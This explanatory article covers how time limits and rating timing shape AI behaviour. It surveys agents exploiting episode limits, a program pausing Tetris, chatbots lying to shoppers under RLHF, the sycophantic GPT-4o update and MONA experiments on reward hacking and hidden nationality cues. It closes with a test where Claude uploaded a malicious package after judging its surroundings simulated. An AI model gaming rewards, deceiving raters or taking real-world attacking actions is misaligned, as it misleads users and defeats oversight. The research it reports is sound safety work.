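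AlphaGo's moves that looked most like the old chess blunders came after its estimate had fallen. The Go commentator David Ormerod considered moves 87 to 101 typical mistakes of a Monte Carlo program. The web page *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol* compares AlphaGo's weak moves with horizon-effect moves and attributes them to a related but different cause.

Since AlphaGo's estimate had already fallen sharply, most of these moves were probably threats that scored well because the search gave weight to poor replies. Some may also have pushed losses beyond the search horizon. The scores AlphaGo assigned to Lee's best replies would settle the question, but Hassabis's tweets give only the value network's output.

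### Newer programs

DeepMind later trained AlphaZero without human games and tested it on 100 positions that AlphaGo had misjudged. Silver told Communications of the ACM that AlphaZero evaluated all of them correctly, without being trained on them specifically. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), from the Go review service AI Sensei, reports that the service's engine, KataGo, would have kept a comfortable lead after Lee's move 78.

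Better training can remove known errors, but it doesn't guarantee a sound evaluation of every position. In *The weakness of AI Go programs*, the programmer Bram Cohen shows a program far stronger than any human letting its opponent surround a large group of its stones and then losing them. Cohen says that people can exploit such weaknesses and that developers find them very difficult to patch. Self-play offers little protection against a kind of attack that neither side uses in the training games.

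In chess, programs that combine learned networks with Monte Carlo tree search have overcome much of the disadvantage that Ramanujan and colleagues measured. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that versions of Leela with a new network won several elite computer tournaments that included Stockfish. A strong policy network can direct the search towards the one reply that springs a trap, which UCT with random playouts had to find by trying every reply. However, tournament results don't show how often either program still makes a useless sacrifice.

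The policy network can also mislead the search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined chess puzzles in which Leela's network favours the right move in its second-to-last layer but switches to a wrong one in its last. The full engine still finds the right move with enough search, but it needs more than it would if it took its move probabilities from the earlier layer. On puzzles the network already solves, the last layer helps. The delay in finding the right move comes from the order in which the program examines moves, so it can occur even when no loss lies beyond the search horizon.

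## Time limits in reinforcement learning

AlphaGo's value network learned from complete games, so any loss that came before the final move counted. Many tasks in reinforcement learning have no final move. A simulated robot could walk forever, so its designers set a time limit on each training episode. An agent that can detect when the limit is approaching may learn to exploit it.

### The Last Moment problem

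Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with an example called the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. The episode ends after T steps.

With T = 10, an agent that jumps at step k earns 1 point and then pays for the 10 − k steps that remain:

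| Step of the jump | Total after 10 steps | Total if the count continues to step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | −18 |
| 5 | −4 | −14 |
| 9 | 0 | −10 |
| 10 | +1 | −9 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

Jumping at the last step is the only way to finish above zero. But the same run scores −9 if scoring continues for ten more steps, and it loses another point with every step after that.

If the designers move the limit to step 20, the best policy is to wait until step 20 to jump. The harm moves with the limit, as it does when the maintenance firm defers a boiler failure. Unlike that firm, or a chess program with a trapped bishop, the agent faces no pending loss at the start. It causes the loss itself to gain 1 point, and does so when it has the least to lose.

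The agent needs to track how many steps remain. Otherwise, state A looks the same at step 1 and step 10, so the agent has to follow the same rule at both. If it always jumps, it scores −8. If it jumps with a fixed probability at each step, it still loses on average, because it is more likely to jump early than to wait until step 10. The best policy without a step count is therefore never to jump.

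### The hopper's photo finish

Pardo and colleagues saw similar behaviour in agents they trained. In their Hopper task, a simulated one-legged robot earns rewards for moving forward and a bonus for each step it stays up. If it falls, the episode ends early. They trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, and limited each episode to 300 steps. Some agents were time-aware, meaning they also received the remaining time as an input.

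The time-aware agents learned to hop and then throw themselves forward just before the time limit, gaining a little extra distance. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". If the simulation had continued, the hopper would generally have fallen.

An agent that falls in this task loses only the rewards it would have earned on the remaining steps. That is 200 steps of reward if it falls with 200 steps left, but only 2 if it falls with 2 left. A time-aware agent can learn this difference. In a related task, balancing a pole, the time-aware agent's value estimate shrank towards zero as the time limit approached, while the estimate of an agent that was not time-aware stayed flat.

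The hoppers without a clock did not learn to dive. The same posture can occur at step 50 and at step 299, and an agent that cannot tell the two apart has to respond to both in the same way. A dive at step 50 would lose most of the episode's reward. These agents also trained less reliably, because the same posture led to hundreds of further rewards early in an episode and almost none near the end. Without discounting, they learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying up.

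Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent without access to the clock can sometimes infer the time from other observations, such as the distance covered. If the limit never changes, an agent with a memory could also count its own steps.

The dive is the right choice if the task is to get as far as possible in 300 steps. It is a fault only if the designers wanted the robot to keep moving and set the limit to make training more efficient.

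### More risk as time runs out

A time limit can also change how much risk an agent takes, even when the agent cannot defer anything. In another problem from Pardo and colleagues, a car is in a queue, nine places from its exit, and earns 1 point only if it gets there in time. Staying in the queue gives it a 50% chance of moving up one place. Trying to overtake gives it an 80% chance of moving up, but also a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the episode.

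Suppose the car has one place to go, and an attempt that neither succeeds nor ends in a crash leaves it where it was. With one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting only 50%. With two steps left, the car does best to wait first and overtake only if waiting fails, which succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking at once. The time-aware agents learned to adjust their choices to the time left and the distance to the exit.

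A car scores 0 if it crashes or arrives late. A car that is running out of time therefore has little to lose by risking a crash, like the AI assistant with a small budget and few rounds left, but the car does not postpone any harm.

### Bootstrapping at the limit

If the limit exists only to make training easier, Pardo and colleagues recommend changing how the agent learns from the last step. Many algorithms learn values by bootstrapping, which means using the learned value of the next state in place of rewards not yet observed. After a step that earns a reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate for the previous state towards a target, y. In partial-episode bootstrapping the target is

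y = r, if the task itself ended the episode, as when the hopper falls

y = r + γv̂(s′), otherwise, even if the time limit has just cut the episode off

where v̂(s′) is the learned value of the next state. A common mistake is to use the first line for both kinds of ending, as if nothing could follow a time limit.

Suppose the hopper can finish its last step upright, earning 1 point and reaching a state with a learned value of 80. Or it can dive, earning 3 points and reaching a state with a value of only 5, because it is about to fall. With γ = 0.99, the two rules give these targets:

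| Last step | Target if the limit counts as an ending | Target with bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Stay upright | 1 | 80.2 |
| Dive | 3 | 8.0 |

Bootstrapping reverses the preference because it includes the rewards that the agent would lose by falling. The learned value serves the same purpose as the terminal value in a controller that plans a fixed distance ahead. The return now extends indefinitely past the time limit, which only marks where the algorithm switches from observed rewards to an estimate.

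With this rule, a hopper trained on episodes of 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. Pardo and colleagues also trained agents to push a cube to a series of targets. The training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In tests lasting 1,000 steps, the agents trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than those trained without it.

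Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, found a similar benefit with a different learning algorithm and physics simulator. The gains were clearest for two simulated animals that often reached the 1,000-step limit. Because they measured total reward, their result supports using the method to learn better movement but does not show how often the agents would otherwise have done something harmful at the end of an episode.

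### Harm that no training run reaches

Hopping suits this method unusually well because the hopper repeats the same few movements and falls soon after a bad landing. An episode of 200 steps therefore contains almost everything the value estimate should include.

Suppose one way of landing is slightly faster but cracks a joint, which breaks 500 steps later. If every episode starts with a new joint and stops by step 200, no joint ever breaks during training. At the cut-off, the algorithm relies on a value learned from other episodes, but those also stopped before any joint broke. Bootstrapping can link rewards from different episodes, but none of those rewards reflects the damage, so the learned values won't either.

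An agent trained this way would probably choose the faster landing and neglect the later damage. It would have no reason to learn to defer the damage, because it would never have been penalized for a joint that broke before step 200. An agent can learn deferral from its rewards only if the harm sometimes falls inside the evaluation window.

Bootstrapping can sometimes work despite a long delay, though. Pardo and colleagues trained an agent on a grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move lost the agent 1 point, and episodes lasted three steps. With bootstrapping, the agent learned to head for the larger reward even when it started too far away to get there in one episode. Episodes started from random squares, so the agent learned the value of squares near that reward from episodes that began beside it. In other episodes, it used those values to update its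 estimates for squares further away.

The same could happen with the joint if some episodes began with a cracked joint close to breaking. The agent's observations would also have to show the crack, since otherwise a damaged joint would look the same as a sound one. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states because an agent that always starts from the same place may never explore some of the states it needs to evaluate.

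The penalty could still be too small to affect the agent's choice. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its size.

### A program that paused Tetris

A program can also avoid losing by stopping the game. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo Entertainment System games. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game and never resumed.

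Murphy's program was not a reinforcement learner, since its designer gave it no reward and it did not train a policy over many episodes. It first inferred an objective from a short recording of a person playing, by searching the console's 2,048 bytes of memory for values that tended to rise as the person made progress, such as the score or the position in a level.

The program then searched for button presses that would raise those values. It kept 40 candidate sequences, each between 50 and 800 frames long, and ran them in a simulation of the console. It used the results to choose the next ten frames, played them and searched again. The console shows about 60 frames a second, so the longest sequences extended about 13 seconds ahead.

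Tetris awards a few points for placing a piece, which probably explains why the program piled up pieces quickly and never completed a line. Its play improved slightly as the screen filled, probably because some of its sequences now reached the end of the game. Then it paused the game just before the piece that would have ended it.

The program avoided the loss rather than delaying it, because the loss never arrives while the game stays paused. A chess player in a lost position can sometimes do the same by giving perpetual check, which draws the game. Pausing was a good move by the program's inferred objective. Murphy wanted a program that would play the game, but the objective did not require it to continue.

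In Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles, pausing had a clearer benefit. With one life left and no good sequence available, the program paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, while it discarded bad sequences and tried random new ones. When it found a good one, it resumed the game and quickly killed three monsters. Waiting improved its chance of escape and had almost no downside.

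Murphy adds that the program probably counted paused frames as modest progress anyway, because some values in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising. It may therefore have scored a pause as slightly better than standing still.

In Super Mario Bros., the console's memory changes little after Mario dies until the game puts him back at a checkpoint. Murphy warns that the longest sequences must extend past this gap, or the program cannot properly avoid death. A search that stopped inside the gap would score a dead Mario almost as highly as a living one. It would undercount the loss because most of it lies beyond the search horizon, and looking further ahead corrects this.

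### Token and turn limits for language-model agents

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents. The model works through a task over many turns, using tools such as web search and reading the results before deciding what to do next. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys this kind of training. A run typically takes from 10 to more than 100 turns and often uses 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The model usually receives a single reward at the end, based on whether it succeeded.

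Training systems stop runs in several ways. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters to answer questions by searching the web repeatedly, and limited both the number of turns and the amount of text in each run. Most of the reward depended on the final answer, so a run that reached either limit before answering did not receive that part.

To test the effect of the limit, they trained another version with a limit of 64,000 tokens instead of 128,000. Many of its runs hit the limit, and the model then began to write less and use its tools less. Only 67% of its runs ended in a valid answer, compared with nearly 100% under the longer limit. Its accuracy on one set of search questions was 22.8% instead of 59.8%.

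The shorter limit changed what the model learned. Nong and colleagues attribute the shorter runs to premature cut-offs, not greater efficiency. However, the harm appeared within the run, as missing and wrong answers, and was reflected in the reward, so the model did not gain by moving a bad outcome past the limit.

Researchers have also used partial-episode bootstrapping to train language models. In *Verlog*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on simple games with limits of 100 or 128 turns, and on a survival game with runs of up to 400. In one setting, they collected experience in segments of eight turns. If a segment stopped before the game was over, the algorithm used the learned value of the next state in place of the missing rewards. According to the *Verlog* conference summary, cutting runs short this way also reduces processor idle time.

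An agent trained on eight-turn segments can still learn about consequences that arrive after eight turns, because it can learn from later segments the value of the state where an earlier one stopped. But if the whole game always restarts after 128 turns, the learned values don't reflect harm that would first appear at turn 200.

### Showing the agent a countdown

In Pardo and colleagues' experiments, only the hoppers that received the remaining time as an input dived. Some language-model agents now receive a similar input. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes a prompt that sets a token budget for tasks on AppWorld, a test environment in which agents operate simulated apps. After each step, the model receives counts of the tokens it has just used and the tokens it has left. The prompt instructs it to revise its plan accordingly.

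Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* explains that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also receive a countdown of their remaining tokens, updated after each tool call. Anthropic trained these models to use this information and to keep working until the end of the task.

Several newer Claude models, including Fable 5.2, can receive a running countdown for a whole task. Anthropic's *Task budgets* recommends this for developers who need to cap cost or waiting time. The model can use the countdown to prioritize work and leave room for a summary. It may occasionally exceed the budget to finish an action, but its output is cut off if it reaches a separate limit on each response.

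These are sensible uses of a countdown. An agent could also use one to time a harmful action, as in the Last Moment problem, if its training had rewarded that. But access to a countdown is not evidence that an agent has learned to do this.

### What agents do near the end of a run

In a 2026 account of building software with long-running agents, Anthropic describes "context anxiety", in which a language model starts to wrap up its work too early because it seems to be approaching the limit on how much text it can handle. Sonnet 4.5 showed this behavior strongly, even though Anthropic had trained it to keep working until the end.

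Summarizing the earlier part of the run to free up space did not stop the agent from wrapping up early, so the developers had to start a fresh agent and give it notes on the work so far. A later model, Opus 4.5, largely stopped wrapping up early, and the developers no longer needed these restarts.

Context anxiety shows that an approaching limit can affect a large language model's work. But the model stops too soon, whereas the hopper uses every step and dives on the last few. Unfinished work is also visible when the run ends, so a reward for the finished product could penalize it. A history of rewards for finishing before a cut-off is only one possible cause of the early wrap-up.

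*BAGEN* (2026) tests how well agents manage their budgets. One of its tests uses Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Partway through a run, the model gets a count of the tokens it has used and must estimate whether it can still finish within the limit. If it predicts that it can, it also estimates a range for the number of tokens it still needs. The test measures whether the model can predict the cut-off. That ability would help it finish on time, but would also help it delay a harm until after the cut-off.

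*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) comes closer to examining what happens after the limit. Agents tried to turn their abilities into something cheaper to run, and 21 of 60 runs ended because the budget ran out. The researchers repeated those 21 runs with the same stated budgets but let the agents continue past them. Some produced much better results, so poor budget tracking had held them back. The comparison measured how much useful work the cut-off had prevented, but it did not test whether the agents had left harm that would appear afterward.

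Researchers could test for deferral directly with a similar method. They would give an agent the same task in the same state, with a countdown showing either few or many steps left. One option would bring an immediate reward and a later penalty, and the environment would keep running after the limit to show when the penalty arrived. If the agent took the option only when the penalty would fall after the limit, and waited longer when the limit moved back, its behaviour would match the Last Moment problem. If it took the option regardless of the countdown, it would more likely be neglecting the penalty or failing to predict it.

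## Feedback given before or after the consequences

People who rate a chatbot's advice usually do so before acting on it. The rating therefore works like a time limit on the evaluation, because later consequences affect training only if the rater anticipated them.

### A rating as a forecast

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's judgements into a reward. In the usual version, people compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each reply a score, r. For two replies A and B,

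P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

so people should choose a reply that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. The language model then trains with this score as its reward, often using PPO, the algorithm that trained the hoppers. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Another method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

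Raters can judge a joke as soon as they read it, but the worth of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it. A rating of advice at the end of the conversation is therefore partly a forecast. It serves as a terminal value, standing in for everything that comes later.

A chess program can steer towards positions that its evaluation overrates, but its moves can't change the evaluation formula. A chatbot, however, can change the rater's forecast by telling the rater something encouraging and false.

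Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Buying the wrong set is worth −1 to the customer, buying the right one at the best price is worth +1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot says that no set qualifies, the customer expects 0. If it says that one does, and the customer is 90% sure of this, the customer expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The purchase is really worth −1, so the chatbot's false claim has made the customer's forecast 1.8 too high.

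### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots in almost exactly this situation. The chatbots advised customers on shopping, restaurants or online courses. In each conversation, the chatbot could see the features of three options, while the customer had to ask about them. Some features were hidden from the chatbot too, so it had to either admit it didn't know or make something up.

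The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and compared the service of two shops, so the "human" feedback came from a language model. To check this substitute, the researchers showed each of ten scenarios to 30 people. The majority preferred the shop the model had chosen in all ten, and the model's purchases matched people's in 95% of cases. Training used 10,000 comparisons from each of the three settings.

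The researchers scored each purchase by its utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If 8K resolution is required and the only two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and the other scores 0.77.

As training on immediate ratings continued, the customers' satisfaction rose and their utility fell. The table gives the final averages for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1. The last three rows are for the remedy that Liang and colleagues propose, in which customers learn a simulated outcome before rating.

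| When customers rated | Training method | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Straight after the conversation | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| After a simulated outcome | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome from a smaller simulator | PPO | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A utility below zero means customers would have done better to ignore the chatbot and buy nothing. The gap between satisfaction and utility was wider with PPO than with DPO. During PPO training, the chatbot keeps generating new replies for the reward model to score, while DPO trains it on a fixed set of comparisons.

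The chatbots got their high ratings partly by making false claims. In one conversation, a customer needed 8K resolution and the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had it, although neither did. In another, the customer wanted the cheapest 8K set. The chatbot recommended a $1,010 set whose resolution it hadn't been given, even though its information showed that a $1,438 set had 8K.

The second conversation is a case of neglect. The bad purchase was avoidable, since a suitable television was available, and the reward did not count it. The first conversation looks more like deferral, because the customer was going to be disappointed whatever the chatbot said. The truth would have disappointed the customer before the rating. The false claim delayed the disappointment until after the purchase and added a wasted purchase, much as White's pawn sacrifice in the trapped-bishop position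 delayed one loss and added another.

But a chatbot that had learned to say yes to every question would also have made both false claims. Every rating in this training run came at the same point, so the results cannot show whether the chatbot's behaviour depended on the timing of the ratings.

### Showing raters an outcome first

Liang and colleagues call their remedy reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It puts two steps between the conversation and the rating:

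1. The customer decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A language model acting as a simulator works out the result, such as whether the television has 8K resolution.
3. The customer learns the result and then rates the service.

With partial hindsight, customers learn only about the item they bought, while with oracle hindsight they learn about all three. Partial hindsight was enough to raise the average utility above zero. In the conversation where no television had 8K resolution, the chatbot trained this way said so.

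Two hundred people then tried chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, half with one trained on immediate ratings and half with one trained with partial hindsight. Each participant got a shopping task with a required feature, questioned the chatbot, decided what, if anything, to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could return the item, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

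| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly the same for both chatbots, so comparing immediate satisfaction would not have revealed the difference. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating had no significant correlation with utility. The study took about five minutes per person, and participants saw prepared replies and did not spend their own money. It shows that people change their ratings when they learn a plain fact about a purchase. A harm that builds up over months is harder to recognise than such a fact.

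The simulator does not have to be accurate for this to work. Liang and colleagues argue that its mistakes don't harm honesty as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot said, which designers can arrange by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. Suppose that, whatever the chatbot said, the simulator wrongly reports 10% of the time that an ordinary television has 8K resolution. A customer who buys one after being falsely promised 8K will then give an average rating of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, which is worse than the 0 for an honest answer.

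The last row of the first table supports this. When the researchers used the chatbot's own small model as the simulator, it predicted outcomes less accurately, but utility still ended well above the −0.71 that immediate ratings produced.

The argument covers mistakes that the chatbot could cause, but not existing mistakes that it could exploit. If the simulator always wrongly treats one brand as having 8K resolution, the chatbot cannot make that error worse, but it can learn to recommend the brand.

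Liang and colleagues also calculate how much a rater can miss by seeing only the first N steps of the real outcome. If each step's reward lies between r_min and r_max, and γ is the discount factor, everything after those steps can change the comparison between two replies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is about 6.3 for 10 steps of hindsight and 0.09 for 50. With γ = 0.99, it is still about 120 with 50 steps of hindsight, so the guarantee is strong only for a user who cares little about the distant future.

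Rating after the outcome is like extending the maintenance firm's contract to see whether it prevents a breakdown or looks for a longer-lasting patch. The chatbots trained with the later rating told the truth about features more often, as one would expect if they had only been neglecting the bad purchase. But the simulated customer always found out about the missing feature before giving the later rating, so no false claim could have gone undiscovered until after it. A test for deferral would need some false claims that customers discover before the rating and others that they discover after it.

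### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

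OpenAI's checks before the release had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings and on side-by-side preferences. Much of the trial therefore had the same evaluation window as the new reward and could not show what that reward left out.

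OpenAI did not publish a test of the thumbs-up reward on its own. It had combined the reward with other changes, including some to the model's memory of past conversations, and thought that each might have contributed. The episode is evidence that rewarding immediate approval can favour agreeable replies and neglect users' later interests. OpenAI reported no sign that the model was timing bad consequences to arrive after a rating.

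In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months later, OpenAI reported that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI also looks at whether people return to ChatGPT daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits cover a longer period than a thumbs-up, but people may return to a source of bad advice because they still believe the advice.

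Ratings of another chatbot show how this can happen. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to find conversations with Claude that might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

The study also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. Some users had sent personal messages that Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Ratings in this group were well below average. Other users had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, and acted on them, but still rated the conversations highly. A later rating therefore helps only if the user has recognised the harm by then. Users also choose which conversations to rate, so the comparison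 does not show how all users would have rated their conversations.

### Approval one step at a time

Liang and colleagues want raters to see more of the future. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, worry that an agent whose reward depends on how things turn out could discover a plan that scores well for reasons its overseers don't understand. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want, and it is especially hard to spot when the agent spreads it over several steps that each look harmless.

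MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent learns to choose the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later rewards. A MONA agent learns to choose the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and r_A is an overseer's approval. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agent takes an action and receives the immediate reward.
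2. The overseer judges how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what it leads to.
3. The training algorithm makes the action more or less likely according to the sum of the two numbers, and ignores all rewards from later steps.

The agent is evaluated over a single step, with the overseer's forecast as the terminal value, whereas bootstrapping would use a value learned from later rewards. A one-step agent would neglect all later consequences without the overseer's approval, but the approval means it can still learn long plans, provided that the overseer can understand the purpose of each step.

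In their main experiment with a language model, Farquhar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. Gemini then wrote a program, and most of its reward for this step depended on how many of its own tests the program passed.

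With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but almost useless. When asked for a program that removes consecutive duplicates from a list, it repeatedly wrote a test that an empty list gives an empty list, and then wrote a program that always returned an empty list. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on proper tests that the researchers had held back.

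The first step counted for a tenth as much as the second. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and the agent's program would pass 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. The totals are 0.09 + 0.7 = 0.79 with thorough tests and 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 with trivial ones, so an ordinary agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, only the 0.09 counts when the agent learns how to write tests. That score is the same for both kinds of test, so the agent gains nothing by making its next step easier.

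The MONA agent received the same scores from the same sources as the ordinary agent and differed only in which steps each score could influence. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on the held-back tests. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

The ordinary agent's programs were wrong from the start, and it weakened the tests that would have revealed this, so it was neither neglecting nor deferring a late harm. An agent could defer a harm in a similar way, though, by using an early step to make a later problem appear after the final score. MONA would also remove the reward for this, as long as the arrangement took more than one step and the overseer did not approve of the first.

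### What step-by-step approval costs

An agent trained this way will not learn an excellent plan that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players at first and proved brilliant only after the game. An overseer who also thought it was a blunder would have withheld approval, and the agent would have learned to avoid the move.

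The agent can still become better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the return an expert would earn after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The agent considers every action and picks the one after which the expert would earn the highest return, which the expert may not always do. If the approval is based on perfect play, the agent plays perfectly.

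Letting the agent count a few more steps for itself is a compromise, but it can lead to a worse choice, as in the trapped-bishop position. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between two paths. The first gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the second gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts one step takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. An agent that counts all three steps takes the first path again.

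Good approval may also be hard to produce. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) followed up another of the original experiments, in which an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees the box go in, but the agent can score twice by blocking the camera with another box. In the results released with the original experiment, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did this 91.5% of the time. Agents trained with MONA and ideal approval never did, and they completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

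Heath then replaced the ideal approval with two learned models, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating. The best version never cheated either, but it completed the task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath attributes the failures to too little training. An agent that rarely pushes a box into a hole has had little opportunity to cheat, so the result does not show whether learned approval would stay safe in a competent agent.

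Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for agents whose plans people can no longer follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking in those systems.

### What the rater misses and what the simulator misses

Liang and colleagues distrust raters' forecasts, while MONA depends on them, but the two methods target different problems. A chatbot that misleads a rater within one reply is hacking its reward in a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA cannot prevent this. Training a chatbot on ratings of individual replies is already close to MONA, since the reward is a person's approval of each reply and does not depend on what happens later. The shopping experiments show what can go wrong when the agent's words can influence that approval.

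Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to treat a damp wall. Repairing the leak is expensive but solves the problem. A cheap sealant makes the wall look dry at once but traps the moisture, and the wall rots after 18 months.

A rater who doesn't know that trapped moisture causes rot will favour the sealant in an immediate rating, and so will a MONA overseer who knows no more than the rater. The chatbot then learns to recommend the sealant despite the rot. Hindsight simulation handles this harm better, because a simulator that covers two years and includes the rot would show the rater a ruined wall.

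The chatbot may know about the rot and still not mention it. A theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states that if an evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, any agent capable enough, by the paper's technical definition, will learn to report what the evaluator believes instead of the truth. Here, the chatbot would call the sealant safe because the rater thinks so. Making the chatbot more knowledgeable would not help unless the feedback improved too.

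Now suppose that the overseer is an experienced builder and the simulator covers only one year. The simulation ends with a dry wall, so a rater who relies on it will favour the sealant, perhaps with more confidence than before. The builder rejects the sealant immediately. MONA does better in this case because the overseer can base approval on a reason to expect rot, even if no simulated outcome shows it.

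The one-year limit also means that an option can look better because it delays damage until after the year ends. If a thin coat of sealant let the wall rot after ten months, and a thick coat delayed the rot until month 14 but made it worse, the simulation would favour the thick coat. The same could happen under MONA if the overseer could foresee problems only a year ahead. Choosing a thick coat takes one step, so restricting the agent to one step would not remove the incentive.

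Liang and colleagues report a real omission of this kind, although it involves missing information and not a late harm. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, and a third listing didn't say whether its racks were adjustable. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight claimed that only the $950 model qualified, and the customer bought it. In the simulated outcome, the customer learned that the racks were adjustable but learned nothing about the other two dishwashers, and so had no reason to lower the rating for overpaying by $180.

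Farquhar and colleagues have another objection to feedback based on outcomes, even when the outcomes are accurate. In another experiment, an agent first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the summary alone. They constructed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and based its decision on the summary's tone. Training with MONA prevented this behaviour.

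The researchers then made approval depend on an outcome. After the agent wrote a summary, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and the summary was approved if the decision was right. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, because this led the copy to the rewarded answer. A rater who saw only that the decisions were accurate would have rewarded those summaries too.

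This experiment gives reason for caution about using hindsight simulation with agents that act over many steps. It doesn't undermine the shopping results, because the outcome there revealed what was wrong with the advice. In the loan task, the outcome looked good and the fault lay in how the agent had reached it. Farquhar and colleagues expect approval to become less safe as it depends more on outcomes, until it amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. They left measuring how quickly this happens to later work.

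### Training on the aftermath

A 2026 proposal would apply hindsight to agents by extending their training examples past the end of the task. Agents usually train on runs that end when the agent succeeds or fails. But if an agent gets around a security restriction to finish its work, people may discover this later, investigate, restrict its access and change how they train its successors. The proposal is to add these later events to the examples and train the model to predict them.

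The proposal was partly motivated by a cybersecurity test in which Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a real public index. Claude had recognised that this would be an attack if its surroundings were real, but decided they were simulated. The proposal's explanation is that a model can know an action's consequences without that knowledge affecting what it does, possibly because its training examples end too early.

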